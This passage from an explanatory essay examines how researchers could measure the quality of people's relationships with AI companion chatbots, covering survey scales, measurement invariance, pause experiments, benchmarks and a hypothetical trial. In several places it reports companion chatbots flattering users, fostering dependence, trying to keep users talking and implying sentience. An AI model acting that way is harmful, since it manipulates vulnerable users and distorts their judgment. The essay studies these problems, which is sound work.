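The woman who quarrelled with her sister might agree with all three. By "care" she could mean that the companion has feelings for her, that it acts like a caring friend, or only that she feels better after talking to it. With a husband, these usually go together, so it rarely matters which she means. But a chatbot can act like a caring friend and make her feel better without having feelings for her. She has also never seen her companion, so if she "misses seeing" it, she presumably misses their conversations.

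An expert who reviewed the draft by Chen and colleagues similarly asked whether the statement was about the AI's sincerity or about how caring it seemed. The reworded version is about whether users believe that the AI's care for them is sincere. This is clearer, but it assumes that the AI cares.

Some questions about human relationships make no sense for an AI. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Love Toward AI*, criticise earlier researchers for replacing "partner" with "AI" in scales that ask about visiting each other's homes. They wrote new questions instead, but then couldn't directly compare love for an AI with love for a person because the two scales used different questions. Smaller changes can matter too. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* describes changing "people online" to "AI chat tools" in an established scale,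 and warns that the new version isn't fully equivalent to the original.

Pictures avoid some of these problems. In one popular measure of closeness, people choose from pairs of circles that overlap to increasing degrees, with one circle for themselves and one for the other person. Baader, Starmer and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing IOS11 as an extended interactive version*, found strong evidence that a version of it works for human relationships. *Connect With Me* used it with Replika users every day for two weeks. But someone might choose heavily overlapping circles either because the companion knows her well or because it repeats her opinions back to her.

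Several new scales avoid borrowed wording, but they don't measure quality in a way that could check satisfaction.

| Scale | Statements | Who answered | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 12 | 716 adults who used AI socially | How rewarding and shared the connection feels |
| Chen and colleagues | 20 | 673 Chinese users of conversational AI | How strong the emotional bond is |
| Li and colleagues | 24 | 899 Chinese adults, 341 of whom had had an AI lover | Six styles of love, such as playful or selfless |

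Banks defines companionship as something the user experiences positively, and one of the 12 statements is that the connection "is satisfying", so a high score partly repeats the satisfaction rating. Chen and colleagues deliberately leave open whether a strong bond is good for the user. That is sensible because, in a survey of 123 Replika users described by Smith and colleagues, those who rated the relationship more highly also showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms.

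### Comparing scores for people and AI

Smith and colleagues add that the 101 Replika users who, on average, felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend were also more satisfied with it. This comparison means little unless a six out of seven for a Replika means the same as a six for a friend. Psychologists call this property *measurement invariance*. They usually assume that people answer each question roughly like this:

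answer = starting point + weight × closeness + random error

The weight is how much the answer rises with each extra point of real closeness. Suppose it is 0.8 for both kinds of partner, but the starting point is 1 for friends and 2 for chatbots, because people expect less of a chatbot. Someone whose real closeness to both is 5 would then answer 5 for the friend and 6 for the chatbot. (These numbers are invented.)

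Researchers test for invariance in three steps:

1. Configural invariance: the questions fall into the same groups for both kinds of partner.
2. Metric invariance: each question also has the same weight for both, so researchers can compare how closeness relates to other things, such as loneliness.
3. Scalar invariance: each question also has the same starting point for both, so researchers can compare averages.

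At each step, researchers force more of the model's numbers to be equal across groups and check whether the model fits people's answers noticeably worse. *Development and Validation of the Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Scale* reports this test for five questions about mental health chatbots. One measure of fit stayed at its maximum of 1.000 through all three steps, whether the researchers compared people by gender, age, or how much they used chatbots and other online services.

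Those comparisons were between groups of people, not kinds of partner. Banks, Chen and colleagues, and Li and colleagues asked only about AI, so they couldn't test whether their scales work the same way for human partners. The closest test is in *Conceptual Invariance, Trajectories, and Outcome Associations of Working Alliance*, where people rated how well they worked with an online therapy programme. The ratings had the same meaning whether or not a clinician supported the people by text or video. It is still unclear whether these ratings are comparable with ratings of a clinician met face to face.

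A scale could pass this test and still be biased. If people gave chatbots an extra point on every question, the result would look like greater closeness, because the test only detects questions whose scores shift by a different amount from the rest. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports experiments in which people expected less empathy from AI than from humans, so AI exceeded their expectations more easily. This could inflate AI's ratings. But people can also rate AI lower, as they did when they felt less heard by replies labelled as AI, so we can't be sure which way the ratings are biased.

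Measuring the change from a first rating doesn't solve this. Kleinert and colleagues used the overlapping circles for both human and AI partners. They avoided subtracting first ratings in their main analyses because people's expectations of AI had already shaped those ratings.

### Why twelve questions may add little to one

In 1980, the psychologist Robert Weiss used the term *sentiment override* for the way happy spouses tend to answer every question about each other favourably, and unhappy spouses unfavourably, with little regard to its content. The woman may do the same. If she is fond of her companion, she will probably agree that it is inspiring, collaborative and good for her without considering each claim separately.

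More questions do make a score more reliable, meaning less affected by chance:

reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between them. If r is 0.6, one question has a reliability of 0.60 and twelve together have 0.95. But if the questions agree mainly because they all reflect a general fondness for the companion, using twelve only measures that fondness more precisely.

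The groups of statements within each new scale overlap a lot. Banks's statements form two groups, one about being enriched by the connection and one about togetherness and care. The two groups correlated at 0.70 in one sample and 0.77 in another, so they shared about half to three-fifths of their variation. Chen and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.81 between the four groups in their scale.

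The overlap could be real, since a companion that supports its user well may also be more inspiring. But it is only partial, because in both studies a model with separate groups fitted the answers better than one with a single general score. The warning banner tested by Ibrahim and colleagues also lowered trust without reliably changing how responsive the AI seemed, which would be odd if both ratings reflected a single feeling.

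Statements that lower the score when users agree, such as "I often feel misunderstood", can help catch people who agree with everything. But Chen and colleagues removed theirs because the answers clustered together regardless of topic, and Banks removed them because they weren't true opposites (feeling alone, for example, isn't the opposite of being together). Agreeing with any statement on either scale therefore raises the score.

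A better check is to ask about something researchers can verify. The woman could estimate how often her companion disagreed with her in the past month, and researchers could count the disagreements in her chats. If users who are fond of their companions overestimate the number and disappointed users underestimate it, their feelings are affecting their answers.

### Asking again later

The woman could rate the companion's advice about the lunch once on the day and again six weeks later, when she knows whether her sister is speaking to her. The second rating can take the consequences into account. Claude users who regretted acting on its advice gave it poor ratings, which suggests people change their minds when they see harm.

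But good advice can turn out badly. If the woman apologises and her sister hangs up, the woman may blame the companion for a sensible suggestion. Delayed ratings also miss harm that users never discover, such as a false belief about why the sister was late. They are therefore most useful for practical advice with visible results.

Researchers can also ask whether users approve of how they use the companion. Knox and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a cigarette now but also wants to stop smoking. The woman could likewise enjoy her evening chats and still wish she had fewer of them.

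Whether people approve of using a companion depends heavily on what else is available to them. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people living in the US who used general chatbots for emotional support, eight of whom also kept diaries for four weeks. Some worried about dependence or one-sided validation but continued, often because therapy cost too much or they didn't want to burden friends. One said, "I actually do wish I had somebody to talk this through." This person might approve of using a chatbot in their current circumstances but still wish they didn't need one. A questionnaire should ask about the two separately, so that unhappiness about the price of therapy isn't mistaken for a problem with the companion.

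Reflection has its own biases. People may disapprove of their use because they are embarrassed by it, or approve because they have already spent a year on it. Many of the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed had drifted into using AI for support from tasks such as drafting emails, without ever deciding to. Asking them to reflect may change how they use it.

### A month without it, or the same hours with people

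Users can't easily tell what their lives would be like without a companion, but researchers can ask a randomly chosen group of them to stop for a while. If those who stop become lonelier than those who continue, the companion was probably helping. If they start calling their friends, the companion may have been taking up time they would otherwise have spent with people.

The pause would have to be long. In 2023, the company behind Replika temporarily removed sexual role-play from its chatbots. Smith and colleagues report that the share of negative posts on a Replika forum was higher for almost a month afterwards. A one-week study could therefore mainly measure the shock of losing a companion. People who quit smoking often miss cigarettes, so missing a companion wouldn't show that it was good for the user either. The most attached users would probably refuse to take part, and some who agreed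 might grieve, so researchers would need to promise that the companion would return unchanged.

Pausing use of a companion shows whether it is better than whatever users do without it. To find out whether it is better than time with a person, researchers can assign some people to spend the same amount of time with one, as in the trial where students who texted another student became less lonely and those who chatted with an AI did not. They should compare outcomes such as loneliness rather than ratings of the partner, because the problems with invariance make ratings of an AI and a person hard to compare.

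The comparison also depends on who the human partner is. A willing stranger supplied by a university may be better company than anyone a lonely user can find alone. People may also put less effort into a conversation with an AI. Kleinert and colleagues found that participants wrote shorter replies when they thought their partner was an AI, which may be one reason they felt less close to it.

### Asking friends, and testing the companion

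A user's spouse or oldest friend might notice changes that the user can't, such as taking offence more quickly or no longer asking about other people. But many users keep their companions secret. Smith and colleagues describe a survey in which Replika users hesitated to tell friends and family about their chatbots. Friends who do know may feel jealous, or may disapprove and be too quick to see harm.

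Researchers could avoid much of this by asking friends only how the user has treated them lately, without mentioning AI. This would also protect the user's privacy. The method wouldn't work for the most isolated users, who may have no friends to ask.

Finally, researchers can test the companion without asking anyone how they feel. Banks describes INTIMA, a *benchmark* (a standard set of tests for AI systems) by Kaffee and colleagues that tests for behaviour that encourages companionship. It covers sycophancy, giving the impression that the AI is sentient, trying to keep the user talking, and presenting AI as better than human company.

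A benchmark can show how a companion behaves in situations its user may never meet. The woman has never told her companion about the lunch from her sister's side, but a researcher could do that in seconds and see whether the companion changes its verdict. The result would directly affect how much her satisfaction counts as evidence.

Scoring the replies is harder. As Banks describes it, the benchmark counts validating people's emotions as sycophancy. A companion could therefore be marked down for saying "That sounds so painful", even if it went on to question the user's behaviour. A test for sycophancy should score accepting feelings separately from approving of actions. Short tests can also miss habits that develop over months of conversation, and a company may change the model soon after the test.

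People can rate a chatbot's behaviour too. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated a chatbot on 30 draft statements about sycophancy, and on empathy and trust. Such ratings could show whether a chatbot seems empathetic without seeming sycophantic. But users are poor at noticing when a chatbot is flattering them, so the raters should probably be outsiders who have read both sides of the story.

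A benchmark measures the product, not a user's relationship with it. Two people could use equally sycophantic companions, one for an occasional laugh and the other to help her decide whether to leave her husband.

### A study that combines them

Suppose researchers recruit 2,800 people who already talk to a chatbot about personal matters and are willing to go without it for two months. The study has four stages:

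1. For two months, each person uses either an affirming companion or a frank one, chosen at random. Both are warm, but the frank one agrees only when it has good reason to. Benchmark tests confirm that they behave differently.
2. Everyone rates their satisfaction. The researchers divide each companion's users into a more satisfied half and a less satisfied half.
3. A random half of each group keeps the companion for another two months, while the rest pause. At the end, the researchers measure loneliness and contact with other people, and ask a friend how the user has treated them. They combine these into a score from 0 to 100, with the weights fixed in advance.
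4. Everyone retells one of their quarrels to the companion from the other person's side, reads its reply, and rates their satisfaction again.

The main result is how much each group gained from having the companion:

benefit = average score of those who kept it − average score of those who paused

The table shows invented results.

| Companion | Satisfaction after two months | Kept it | Paused | Benefit |
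|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | Higher | 68 | 60 | 8 |
| Frank | Lower | 57 | 56 | 1 |
| Affirming | Higher | 66 | 65 | 1 |
| Affirming | Lower | 58 | 57 | 1 |

Among people who kept the affirming companion, the more satisfied users were doing much better than the less satisfied ones (66 compared with 58). But satisfied users who paused did almost as well, so satisfied users were probably happier to begin with or had better friends. An ordinary survey of only those who kept the companion might lead researchers to credit it for the difference.

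With 350 people in each of the eight groups, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3 standard deviation difference in benefit between more and less satisfied users of the same companion. Participants would know they had lost their companion, and satisfied users might report feeling worse simply because they resented the loss. The friends' reports would help, as long as the friends didn't know who had paused.

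In this study, a good relationship is one that makes the user's life better, so the results couldn't persuade someone who thinks that quality is only satisfaction, or that it requires a partner who cares. By the study's definition, satisfaction would track quality if the more satisfied users of a companion benefited clearly more than the less satisfied ones, and if their ratings held up after they had read its reply to the other side. It would not track quality if both groups benefited equally, or if the affirming companion got higher ratings than the frank one without bringing more benefit. Results like those in the table would mean that satisfaction is a useful guide to quality for the frank companion but nearly useless for the affirming one.
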